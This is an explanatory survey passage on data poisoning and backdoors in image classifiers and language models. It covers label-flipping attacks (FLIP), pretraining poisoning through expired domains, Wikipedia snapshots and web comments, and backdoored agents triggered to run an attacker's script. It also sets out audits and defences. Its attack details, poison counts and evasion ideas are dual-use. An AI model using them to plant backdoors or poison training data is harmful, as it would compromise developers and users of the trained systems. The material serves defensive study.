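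Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, tested four standard influence methods on an easy case. They trained networks on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". These networks classified every new zero as an aeroplane, while networks trained without the zeros were close to guessing. The 150 zeros were clearly responsible, yet none of the four methods consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential examples. Koh and Liang's method put frogs at the top. The loss on the zeros was generally several orders of magnitude lower than the loss on the photographs.

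Measuring the effect of deleting one example at a time is also poorly suited to finding the attack. If 50 poisons have the same effect, removing one leaves 49 and the prediction barely changes. A poison's low influence score may then be accurate but useless for identifying it.

Hammoudeh and Lowd correct the scores by dividing each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Their best method also drops H and uses copies of the model saved during training, because a poison that has a tiny loss at the end had a larger one earlier. The score is

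score(z, test) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) · cos(∇L(z), ∇L(test))

The sum is over the saved copies of the model, ηₜ is the training step size when copy t was saved, and b is the number of examples in a batch. The formula uses the label the model gave the test example, so poisons that pushed the model towards that label get high positive scores.

This method looks for almost exactly what gradient matching creates. It might still do worse against that attack than against others, because Geiping and colleagues align only the sum of the poisons' gradients, and individual poisons could be less well aligned. Hammoudeh and Lowd's four main tests did not include gradient matching.

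### Finding the target as well as the poison

The corrected scores can also help a defender who has not seen a failure but has some inputs worth checking. For an ordinary input, the scores of the training examples form roughly a bell curve. For an attack's target, the poisoned examples form an extra clump at the high end. Hammoudeh and Lowd take a score near the top of each input's list, measure how far it lies above the median relative to the usual spread, and rank the inputs by the result.

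The defender then deletes the training examples that score unusually high for the top-ranked input, retrains, and repeats until the suspicious prediction changes. The table gives the results when the defender starts from a known target.

| Attack | Poison rate | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed | Attack success rate beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of noise in recordings of spoken digits | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 99.8% |
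| Pixel or noise trigger in images | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% |
| Altered film reviews | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% | 97.9% |
| Clean-label images | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% |

Clean-test accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The attack success rate on the chosen target was zero afterwards, but this is weak evidence because the procedure stops only when the prediction changes. Stronger evidence comes from other inputs with the same trigger, where tracing one spoken digit cut the success rate from 100% to 4.7% and tracing one image cut it from 90.5% to 11.9%.

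Precision is also much higher than in the earlier example, where 8% of flags were right. In the clean-label attack, the method deleted about 33 of the 50 poisons and about 5 of the 25,000 clean training images. Precision is higher because the defender knows the target and looks only for examples that affect that one prediction.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) introduced that clean-label attack, which surrounds the target's representation with several poisons instead of placing one on top of it. It was the hardest of the four to trace, so Hammoudeh and Lowd used it to test the defence against an attacker who knows about it and tries to keep the influence scores low. The target's average rank worsened only from 1.16 to 1.28. However, the full calculation required too much computation, so this attacker used fewer poisons and a rough approximation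 of the scores. An attacker with more computing power might do better.

They acknowledge that the method can fail when there are only a few poisons, or when poison makes up about 10% of the data and is no longer unusual. It also works only if the defender checks the target input. The owner of the luggage scanner would have to run the check on that particular bag, and has no reason to single it out beforehand.

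### Filters that need no observed failure

A defender can instead try to remove poisoned images before an attack succeeds. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, use the fact that feature collision gives a poisoned dog image a representation close to those of fish images. For every training image, their filter finds the k images with the most similar representations and discards the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. If k is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons near the target can't outnumber the real fish among those k images.

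The filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons in 16 feature-collision attacks of 50 poisons each and stopped all 16 attacks, but it also removed 0.6% of the clean images. Removing the images farthest from the average of their class caught 395 of the poisons. In a training set of 50,000, 0.6% is about 300 clean images, so with 50 poisons, only about one in seven of the images the filter removed would be poisoned. Against Zhu's attack, the filter removed 4.3% of the clean images from a fine-tuning set of only 500.

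These results depend on conditions the defender may not have. Peri and colleagues computed the representations with a network already trained on clean images, so the poison could not distort them. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which presents a stronger attack of the same kind, found that poisons usually passed the filter when they outnumbered the images in the target's true class. The filter was also less effective when the target belonged to none of the training classes. More seriously, gradient matching doesn't need a collision. Geiping and colleagues found that the representations of their poisoned dog images stayed, in effect, among those of other dogs.

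*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) filters by gradient instead, dropping examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest early in training. This suits Geiping's attack better, because if a dog image pushes the network the way a mislabelled fish would, its gradient probably differs from those of most dog images. Filtering early matters because a poison's gradient becomes very small once the network has learned it.

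Both filters can also discard honest examples. A photo of an unusual dog breed, for example, may have few neighbours with the same label and an isolated gradient. A large group of similar poisons, however, might not look isolated. Unlike tracing from a known target, neither filter shows the defender what the attacker wanted.

### How far to trust influence on language models

Researchers have also used influence scores to look for poison in summarization data and for bad labels in preference pairs. For a language model, the test example is a prompt and its output, and H is so large that every practical method approximates it. Retraining without the top-ranked training text is therefore needed to check whether it caused the output.

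In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, ranked the training examples by their influence on toxic outputs, deleted the highest-ranked examples and retrained. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The high-ranked examples often contained many common, harmless tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the".

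Subtracting each example's influence on non-toxic outputs and scoring single tokens instead of whole documents improved the ranking. The final method cut toxicity by up to a factor of ten, but it trained the model against the flagged tokens instead of just deleting them, so not all of that improvement comes from better tracing.

Toxic language is spread through web text, so there may be no small set of examples responsible for it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) chose behaviours that should depend on particular sentences. They trained GPT-2-style models, a small design from 2019, on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each behaviour, they trained one model on all the data and another on the data without the sentences that contained the behaviour. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed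 sentences must have mattered for those questions, so a good influence method should rank them highly.

They compared three approximations. GradSim ignores H and measures how similar two gradients are. TrackStar estimates H from how gradients vary together across the data. K-FAC approximates H layer by layer from smaller matrices, and is in theory the most faithful. K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar was slightly ahead on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest.

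All three did better than chance, but the results varied widely. For one grammatical pattern, which allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30%. For facts linking two names, such as a capital and its country, it was 35% with one set of training text and 26% with Wikipedia. An ordinary keyword search scored 100% on reflexives but did worse than the best influence method on most of the others.

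The other top-ranked sentences were often less directly related to the question. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". With K-FAC and Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. This may partly reflect how the models learn, since sentences with one name are much more common.

About 22% of the top-ranked sentences for facts were fragments without a proper verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing each gradient by its norm, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. The same correction let Hammoudeh and Lowd find the handwritten zeros, but on text it can replace one bias with another.

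The percentages above also come from a ranking that subtracts each sentence's influence on a wrong version of the answer. Without this step, the rankings for reflexives and words like "anymore" were not good enough. Someone investigating a poisoned output could similarly compare it with the output the model should have given, if they know what that is.

It's unclear how well any of this carries over to current models, which are far larger. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, although influence scores change with the random seed. They also searched a sample of about five million sentences instead of the full training text.

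## Attacks that change only class labels, and audits for label errors

Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labeled ImageNet's more than 14 million photographs. A developer who hires such workers supplies the images, so the workers can't add a trigger to them. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed that colluding annotators could still plant a backdoor using FLIP, an attack that changes some labels but none of the images.

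### Choosing labels that imitate a backdoor

FLIP is a little like gradient matching, but the attacker adjusts labels instead of pixels. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify trucks as deer whenever a faint striped pattern covers the picture.

1. The attacker trains a private network on data that includes striped trucks labelled "deer", and saves copies of it during training.
2. From a saved copy with parameters θ, one training step on a batch containing striped trucks leads to parameters θ′. A second step, also from θ, uses the same batch with the stripes removed and leads to φ′. The attacker adjusts the labels in the second batch to minimise ‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖². These labels can be mixtures, such as 60% truck and 40% deer.
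3. An annotator has to submit a single class for each image. The attacker therefore ranks the images by how far the strongest wrong class outweighs the true one, and changes the labels at the top of the list.

If the two steps always matched, training on the unmarked images would reproduce the backdoored network exactly. They match imperfectly, but closely enough for the attack to work. The table gives results for ResNet-32, a small network, on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

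| Labels changed | Share of labels | Clean-test accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.1% | 54.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.7% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.7% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.9% | 99.8% |

An accuracy loss of 1.7 points at 1,000 label changes is well outside the usual variation between seeds. However, giving the target label to 1,000 random source-class images lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, so a developer who noticed the drop could reasonably blame careless annotators. Those random changes produced an attack success rate of only 16%. Choosing the images whose pixels most resembled the trigger raised it to 18%, which suggests that a person couldn't pick out FLIP's choices by looking for stripes.

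The attack works best when the attacker can choose from all 50,000 images. Changing 1,000 labels gave a success rate of 62.5% when the attacker had access to 40% of the images, and 15.7% with access to 20%. A single dishonest worker would therefore struggle to carry it out. The success rate also depends on the trigger, and was only 21% for 1,000 changes when the trigger was three altered pixels.

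### Harming one group of inputs without a trigger

Annotators can also do damage without a backdoor. Jagielski and colleagues' subpopulation attack uses a network's representations to sort images into 100 clusters, then adds images like those in one cluster, all with the same wrong label. *Fragile Giants*, a 2024 follow-up, defines a version that flips labels in the existing data. That version should need fewer poisoned examples, because each flip also removes a correct label.

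For each cluster of CIFAR-10 images they targeted, Jagielski and colleagues added about as many poisoned images as the cluster had genuine ones, roughly 180 in a training set of 25,000. The error rate rose by an average of 62 points on the five worst-hit clusters and by 1.3 points on other images. With half as much poison, the increase on the worst-hit clusters was 29 points. These were the most vulnerable of 100 clusters, and the attacker knew the victim's network design. When the attacker used a different network to find the clusters, the increase was about 16 points.

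The attack can target a group that people care about. In census data used to predict income, it reduced accuracy from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women whose education ended with high school.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on defences. Suppose a learning algorithm chooses the label for each group using only the training examples in that group. If half of those examples have one label and half another, nothing in the group shows which half is genuine. For n examples from k groups, an attack of at most n/k examples is therefore enough to prevent the algorithm from reliably returning the model it would have learned from clean data. Real networks only partly fit this description, and no group in the experiments fell to 0% accuracy. The proof also doesn't cover defences in which a person inspects the images.

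### How confident learning finds a wrong label

Looking at every picture takes a lot of work, so developers use software to decide which labels to check. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, recommends confident learning for this. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang designed the method in *Confident Learning* (2019) to find accidental labeling errors.

The method needs a probability for every class on every image, from a model that did not train on that image. A model that has memorised a wrong label would give it a high probability. The developer therefore divides the data into several parts and gets the probabilities for each part from a model trained on the others. Each class j then gets a threshold:

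t_j = average probability of class j over the examples labelled j

An image labelled i probably belongs to class j if its probability for j is at least t_j. If the image reaches the thresholds for several classes, the method picks the one with the highest probability. It flags the image if that class differs from the given label.

Here is a dataset of six images.

| Image | Given label | Cat | Dog | Truck | Result |
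|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | Cat |
| 2 | Cat | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | Flagged as a dog |
| 3 | Dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | Dog |
| 4 | Dog | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | No threshold reached |
| 5 | Truck | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Truck |
| 6 | Truck | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | No threshold reached |

The thresholds are 0.60 for cats, 0.60 for dogs and 0.90 for trucks. Image 2 reaches the dog threshold, so the method flags it. Image 4 scores higher for cat than for dog, but its cat score of 0.55 is below the threshold, so the method does not flag it.

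Now suppose image 2 is one of many similar dogs that an attacker has labelled "cat". The model that scores image 2 was trained on the others, so it has learned to classify dogs of this kind as cats. It might give image 2 probabilities of 0.70 for cat and 0.25 for dog. The cat threshold rises to 0.80, image 2 reaches no threshold, and the method misses it. Holding out image 2 doesn't help when the other mislabelled dogs are still in the training data.

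Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of an image being mislabelled depends only on its true class. Honest errors often roughly fit this assumption. If 2% of dog images are labelled "cat" at random, each mislabelled image has plenty of similar dog images with the correct label. An attacker can break the assumption by choosing which dog images to relabel.

Filters that remove examples with a high loss have the same weakness. Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM, which repeatedly trains a model and drops the examples the model fits worst. They even gave it the number of poisoned examples. TRIM removed all the damage on one group of faces, but on another the damage rose from 24 to 26 points. In a small constructed example, the model had learned the attacker's label for the group, so TRIM deleted the genuine examples.

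### Label audits tested on FLIP

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tested confident learning and several other audits on FLIP with 1,500 changed labels. One attack made trucks pass as deer and another made dogs pass as cats.

They first tested how much it weakens an audit to take its representations from a network trained on the poisoned labels. Their neighbour check adapts the filter of Peri and colleagues, ranking images by how many of their 20 nearest neighbours have a different label. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the dog attack, the check scored 0.546 with representations from the poisoned network and 0.995 with the same network trained on clean labels. A defender doesn't have clean labels, but the comparison shows that the poison caused the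 low score. During training, the network had moved the relabelled dogs in among the cats.

A defender can avoid this by using a network trained without the labels. DINOv2, a public network trained on images alone, raised the score to 0.967. Dey and Islam then used its representations for every audit in the table, including confident learning. For each audit, they deleted the same number of images, 2,981 in the truck attack and 2,728 in the dog attack, and then retrained the victim.

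| Audit | Attack success, trucks as deer | Attack success, dogs as cats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Confident learning | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| Neighbour check | 8.6% | 53.6% |
| Class averages | 0.2% | 25.7% |

The class-average audit compares each image with the average representation of every class and flags images that fit another class better than their labeled class. It did far better than confident learning, although confident learning had the higher detection score in the dog attack, 0.959 to 0.951. That score covers the ranking of all 50,000 images, but the defender deletes only the top 5% or 6%, where confident learning put fewer poisons. Confident learning would probably have done worse with a network trained on the poisoned labels instead of DINOv2.

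The dog attack is harder to stop because its changes look more like honest mistakes. For 265 dogs in the training set, at least half of the nearest neighbours in the DINOv2 representation are cats, so the label "cat" would not look strange on them. No truck has deer as at least half of its neighbours. When Dey and Islam restricted the truck attack to label changes that the neighbour check would not flag, its success rate fell to 0.2%, even without an audit.

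SPECTRE, the strongest of the outlier detectors for representations, also stopped the truck attack in both groups' experiments. Dey and Islam found that it had to delete a fifth of the training data to do so, and that the dog attack still succeeded 51% of the time after the same deletion.

The class-average audit no longer outperforms the simpler neighbour check when the attacker knows about the audit. Dey and Islam let an attacker discard any label change that the audit would rate as suspicious. On dogs and cats, the audit then caught 1.4% of the remaining changes, while the neighbour check caught 58.5%. But discarding the suspicious changes also weakened the attack, which succeeded less than 30% of the time even without a defence. An attacker who chose the labels from the start to evade the audit might do better, but Dey and Islam did not test that.

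All of these results come from CIFAR-10, whose images of animals and vehicles resemble the web images DINOv2 was trained on. Whether DINOv2's representations would work as well for medical scans or satellite images is an open question.

### Limiting the damage with a vote

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned data without removing it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into k parts and train a separate model on each. Every model votes on a new input, and the class with the most votes is the prediction. If the attacker can change only labels, the developer assigns images to parts without using their labels. Each changed label then affects only one part, and so at most one vote.

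Suppose class A gets a votes and the runner-up, B, gets b. The worst that one changed label can do is move a vote from A to B, which narrows the gap by two. After r changes the count is at worst a − r to b + r, so A still wins as long as

a − r > b + r, which means r < (a − b)/2

If 150 of 250 models vote for "truck" and 60 vote for "deer", changing up to 44 labels can't change the prediction, but changing 45 could produce a tie. Even if the developer's data is already poisoned, clean data would have produced the same prediction as long as the attacker changed no more than 44 labels. That prediction could still be wrong, and the vote doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the data.

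If the attacker can also change images, adding or removing one example still affects one vote. Altering an example can affect two votes, because the new version may be assigned to a different part. The same margin then withstands 44 added examples or 22 altered ones.

Larger values of k allow larger margins but leave each model with less data. The table shows this tradeoff on CIFAR-10. Its last column shows the number of changes for which half the test images still have a correct and guaranteed prediction.

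| What the attacker can do | Models | Clean-test accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change labels | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| Change labels | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| Change labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| Add or remove images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Add or remove images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Protecting against label changes is easier because the developer can trust the images. All 1,000 models share a representation learned from the whole dataset without labels, and each then learns the classes from only its own 50 labels. If the images may be poisoned too, each model must be trained only on its own part of the data. The guarantee then covers nine added images, far fewer than the 180 or so in the subpopulation attacks.

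The figure of 392 changes falls between the 300 with which FLIP succeeded 55% of the time and the 500 with which it succeeded 87% of the time. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models can't guarantee a prediction against 500 changes. The attack might still fail with 500 or more, since the calculation assumes that every changed label changes a model's vote. Better guarantees may be hard to find. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition-and-vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

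The figures in the table also come from ordinary test images. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee extends to backdoors only if the trigger would not cause models trained on clean data to misclassify the image. Even then, the correct class may win by fewer votes on an image of a striped truck than on one of a plain truck, and only the votes on the striped image determine how many changed labels that prediction can withstand.

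## Backdoors planted in pretraining text

Pretraining text has no labels to audit. Much of it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker doesn't need to work as an annotator. But a developer's crawler may never collect the poisoned page, or the developer's filters may remove it.

### How poison could get into a web crawl

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for attackers to ensure that their poisoned data ends up in a training dataset, one of which is to buy expired domains. Buying enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of the images in each of ten datasets.

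The second way is to edit Wikipedia articles just before they are copied into a snapshot. Wikipedia periodically publishes a snapshot of all its articles, and the program that makes it goes through them in a documented order, so an attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach a given article. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps whatever was there when the program copied the article. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

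Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern pretraining dataset, however. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open dataset. They asked whether an attacker could reach the rest of the web by posting in comment sections. To avoid harming real websites, they took pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, had already collected, replaced the comments with their own text and ran the pages through the Dolma 3 filters.

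Of the 181,857 pages they scanned, 3.4% had comments. The program that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters for length, repetition, language and quality then kept 5.5% of those pages. The chance that an attempt on a random page puts poison in the final dataset is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages. The true number could be higher, because a page that displays comments may block automated posting, and other developers' filters may be stricter. It could also be much lower, because most of the failures in this calculation are pages with no comment section, which an attacker could skip.

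The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but the poison made little difference to whether a page was removed. Pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%. Advertisements also put an outsider's words on other people's pages, but they failed as a way to plant poison because the crawler didn't save their text.

### How many documents are enough

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison in pretraining text could survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, then used clean data for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared in the prompt, another made it reveal its private instructions, and the third made it favour particular products or false facts. The fourth,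 a trigger meant to switch off the model's refusals, did not survive. The gibberish attack also worked when only 0.001% of the dataset was poisoned.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that larger models were not safer. The earlier results had suggested they might be, because poisoning a fixed percentage of the data becomes harder as datasets grow. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the gibberish backdoor.

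With 250 documents, the backdoor worked about equally well at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution by clean text. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

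The figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to a simple behaviour in models that had only been pretrained. Souly and colleagues did not check whether the backdoor survived post-training. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model's language. A fixed count also does not describe every attack, since the percentage of poisoned data matters for Phantom Transfer, a fine-tuning attack.

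*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French-English models with harmless backdoors deliberately planted during pretraining on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Each of two three-word Latin triggers switched the model's output from English to another language. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, switched about 90% of the time, and the 24-billion-parameter model 99% of the time. The training data included 25,600 documents per trigger, about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, so the result doesn't establish a minimum. It does show that a backdoor can survive pretraining on trillions of clean tokens.

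### A backdoor that runs a command

A backdoored language model that operates a computer can do more damage than one that only outputs gibberish. A command-line agent carries out a request by writing commands, which a program then runs on the user's machine. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could make such an agent download and run an attacker's script. The attacker can change the script at any time, so the backdoor's effect can change after the model is trained.

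Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned. All later training was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks whose results a program can check.

Earlier attacks mostly poisoned the data with demonstrations, which are imitation conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds as the attacker wants. Hu and colleagues also used declarations, which are documents that state the attacker's rule as a fact. If the rule were that a shop closes on Tuesdays, for example, a demonstration would be a chat in which a customer asks about Tuesday and the assistant says the shop is closed. A declaration would be a line in a newsletter or forum post saying that the shop closes on Tuesdays.

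The experiments also used two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other is an ordinary string, any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company could type without any help from the attacker.

The table shows how often the finished agents wrote the malicious command. Hu and colleagues drew 32 samples for each prompt and counted a success if any sample contained the command.

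| Trigger | Model size | Declarations, any of 32 samples | Declarations, single sample | Demonstrations, any of 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary string | 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

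Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 samples contains a malicious command is reasonable when an agent may encounter the trigger many times. For a user who encounters it once, the lower per-sample rate applies, which is still about one in two for the 4B model with the ordinary string. With the rare string, the successes were concentrated on a few prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per sample, about 44% of prompts would have produced at least one malicious command in 32 samples, but only 10.5% did.

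Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a response, which clean conversations later overwrite, while declarations teach a belief that clean training never contradicts. They did not test this explanation directly. Still, declarations are much more effective than demonstrations, and a filter that looks only for imitation conversations would miss them.

Success rose with model size on average, but individual runs varied a lot. Three 1.7B models that differed only in the random seed ranged from 24% to 84% with the ordinary string. Graf and colleagues also tested poison with no trigger, training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on question-and-answer text that favoured one company over its rival. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the pretrained models' preference for the favoured company increased by about 19 points at every size. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that increase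 remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, so larger models do not always retain more poison.

The difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may also come partly from the tasks and not the trigger. The prompts with the ordinary string asked for help setting up software, and some mentioned a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script was a plausible response. The prompts with the rare string were unrelated tasks, such as finding recently changed files, and Hu and colleagues had removed any that involved downloading or installing. Their controls did not include setup requests with other companies' paths, so it's unclear how closely the behaviour depends on the name.

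The usual checks on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoors. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a model trained without poison. On 300 ordinary requests for terminal commands, no finished agent wrote the malicious command. When Hu and colleagues replaced the trigger in the rare-string prompts with a harmless identifier, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples, or about 19 in 32,000. A developer who sampled on that scale and searched the output for unfamiliar web addresses might find the command.

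Testing the model before fine-tuning doesn't help much either, even for someone who knows the trigger. With the rare string as the trigger, the attack on the 4B model succeeded 0.4% of the time after pretraining and 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests, so it rarely produced the poisoned behavior.

### What a filter would have to remove

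Hu and colleagues repeated the rare-string attack on the 4B model with less poison. They did not run a filter, but the smaller amounts can stand for what a filter might leave behind. Going from 0.1% to 0.0005% means removing

1 − 0.0005/0.1 = 99.5%

of the poison. The table gives the results after all the later training, with one run at each rate.

| Poison rate | Poisoned documents | Share removed | Success, any of 32 samples | Success, single sample |
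|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 0% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 90% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 99.5% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

Removing 99.5% of the poison reduced the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%, or about 14 of roughly 1,000 test prompts. Those 14 are unlikely to be chance, because the agent never wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% as the poison decreased is probably noise between runs. The starting figure is noisy too, since three seeds at 0.1% ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% and this comparison uses the highest.

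On these numbers, a filter that caught 90% of the poison would have prevented most of the harm. In five other runs with 250 poisoned documents, across different sizes and triggers, no agent wrote the malicious command, but a filter would have to catch 99.95% of 500,000 documents to leave only 250. Even that might not stop a simpler attack, because 250 documents were enough for the gibberish backdoor.

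A real filter would also differ from random removal because it would catch the poisoned documents that look most suspicious and leave those that look most like ordinary text. It is an open question whether the remaining poisoned documents would implant the backdoor more or less effectively than a random sample.

False alarms matter little here because clean text is plentiful. Wrongly discarding 1% of 100 billion clean tokens would remove one billion, and developers already discard far more than that. Godey and colleagues kept 1.9 trillion of 4.7 trillion English tokens after a first check on writing quality. A developer can therefore use a fairly aggressive filter, as long as it finds nearly all the poison.

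It's not known whether any filter could do this against declarations. Hu and colleagues argue that their documents would be hard to catch because they read like normal technical writing, but they did not test a filter on them. They may be too pessimistic, because every document contains a command with the same web address, and a program could flag an unfamiliar address that appears in thousands of unrelated documents. An attacker could use many addresses, but each would then appear in fewer documents. Counting addresses would also produce false alarms, because other sites copy install commands from legitimate software projects.

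Searching for repeated text fails when the attacker never includes the trigger or the response in the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) adapted gradient matching from images, where Geiping and colleagues had used it, to text. They chose a secret prompt and response, then searched for other text whose gradient pointed the same way as the pair's. Models trained from scratch on data containing this text learned to associate the prompt with the response, though neither was in the data. Less than 0.005% of the tokens were poison, and benchmark scores did not change noticeably.

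They wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it, which is less demanding than an attacker's goal. They counted a success when the right token was among the model's 20 most likely predictions, and they did not test whether the association survived post-training. They also assumed they knew the victim model's design and tokenizer. The poison consisted of nearly meaningless strings of words. An existing quality classifier rated all of it as low quality, so a developer who already filters for quality would probably have removed it. This is the clearest success for a filter among these studies, but nobody had tried to disguise the text.

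Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the less natural kinds of poison, such as the text for a gibberish attack, but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change the model's beliefs. Declarations might survive too because they are written as claims, although rewriting could garble an exact command or web address.

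### Records of where text came from

If poisoned text reads like any other text, its origin may be more informative than its wording. A provenance record lists each document's source, collection date and cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the document's content and changes if the content does.

To defend against the expired-domain attack, the people who compile a dataset can publish a hash of every image, so that anyone who downloads an image later can check that it hasn't changed. Carlini and colleagues report that six of the ten datasets they examined adopted this check. The check also rejects images that a website has harmlessly resized, and it can't help if the page was already poisoned when the compilers first saw it.

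Two recommended defenses for Wikipedia are to visit articles in a random order when taking a snapshot, or to hold back recent edits until trusted editors have had time to revert malicious ones. Both address the attack because it depends on the snapshot capturing a malicious edit in the few minutes before someone corrects it.

Comments are more difficult because a stranger can post one on a reputable page, and a record kept for the whole page doesn't distinguish the comment from the rest of the text. Graf and colleagues propose that developers remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find newly added text. They did not test any of these. Removing comments would stop an attacker who uses only comments, but not one who publishes whole pages. It would also discard honest discussion, and they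 did not measure how much that would harm the model.

### Auditing the model and watching its actions

A developer who can't be sure the data is clean can search the trained model for a trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for such searches that includes a set of poisoned models and compares four methods. It also offers some evidence that poisoning can have visible side effects. Some of its backdoored models scored very differently on tests of truthfulness, and the poisoned models became easier to jailbreak. Hu and colleagues saw no such change, but their benchmarks tested general knowledge and reasoning, so a developer might learn more from a wider set of tests.

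The alternative is to stop the agent from acting on the backdoor without having to find it. Whatever the trigger is, the harm happens only when the computer runs the command. Hu and colleagues consider this approach more practical than cleaning the data. They suggest running agents in an isolated environment with few permissions, allowing only approved commands, asking a person to confirm risky ones, or having a classifier check each command first. They did not test any of these defenses on their poisoned agents.

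An isolated environment should limit the damage even if nobody recognises the command as malicious. Confirmation by a person is less certain to work, particularly when the user has asked an agent to set up software, which is where the attack was strongest. That user expects the agent to download an installer and may well approve a command that appears to do so. A list of approved web addresses would be stricter, but it would also block legitimate installers from addresses not on the list.

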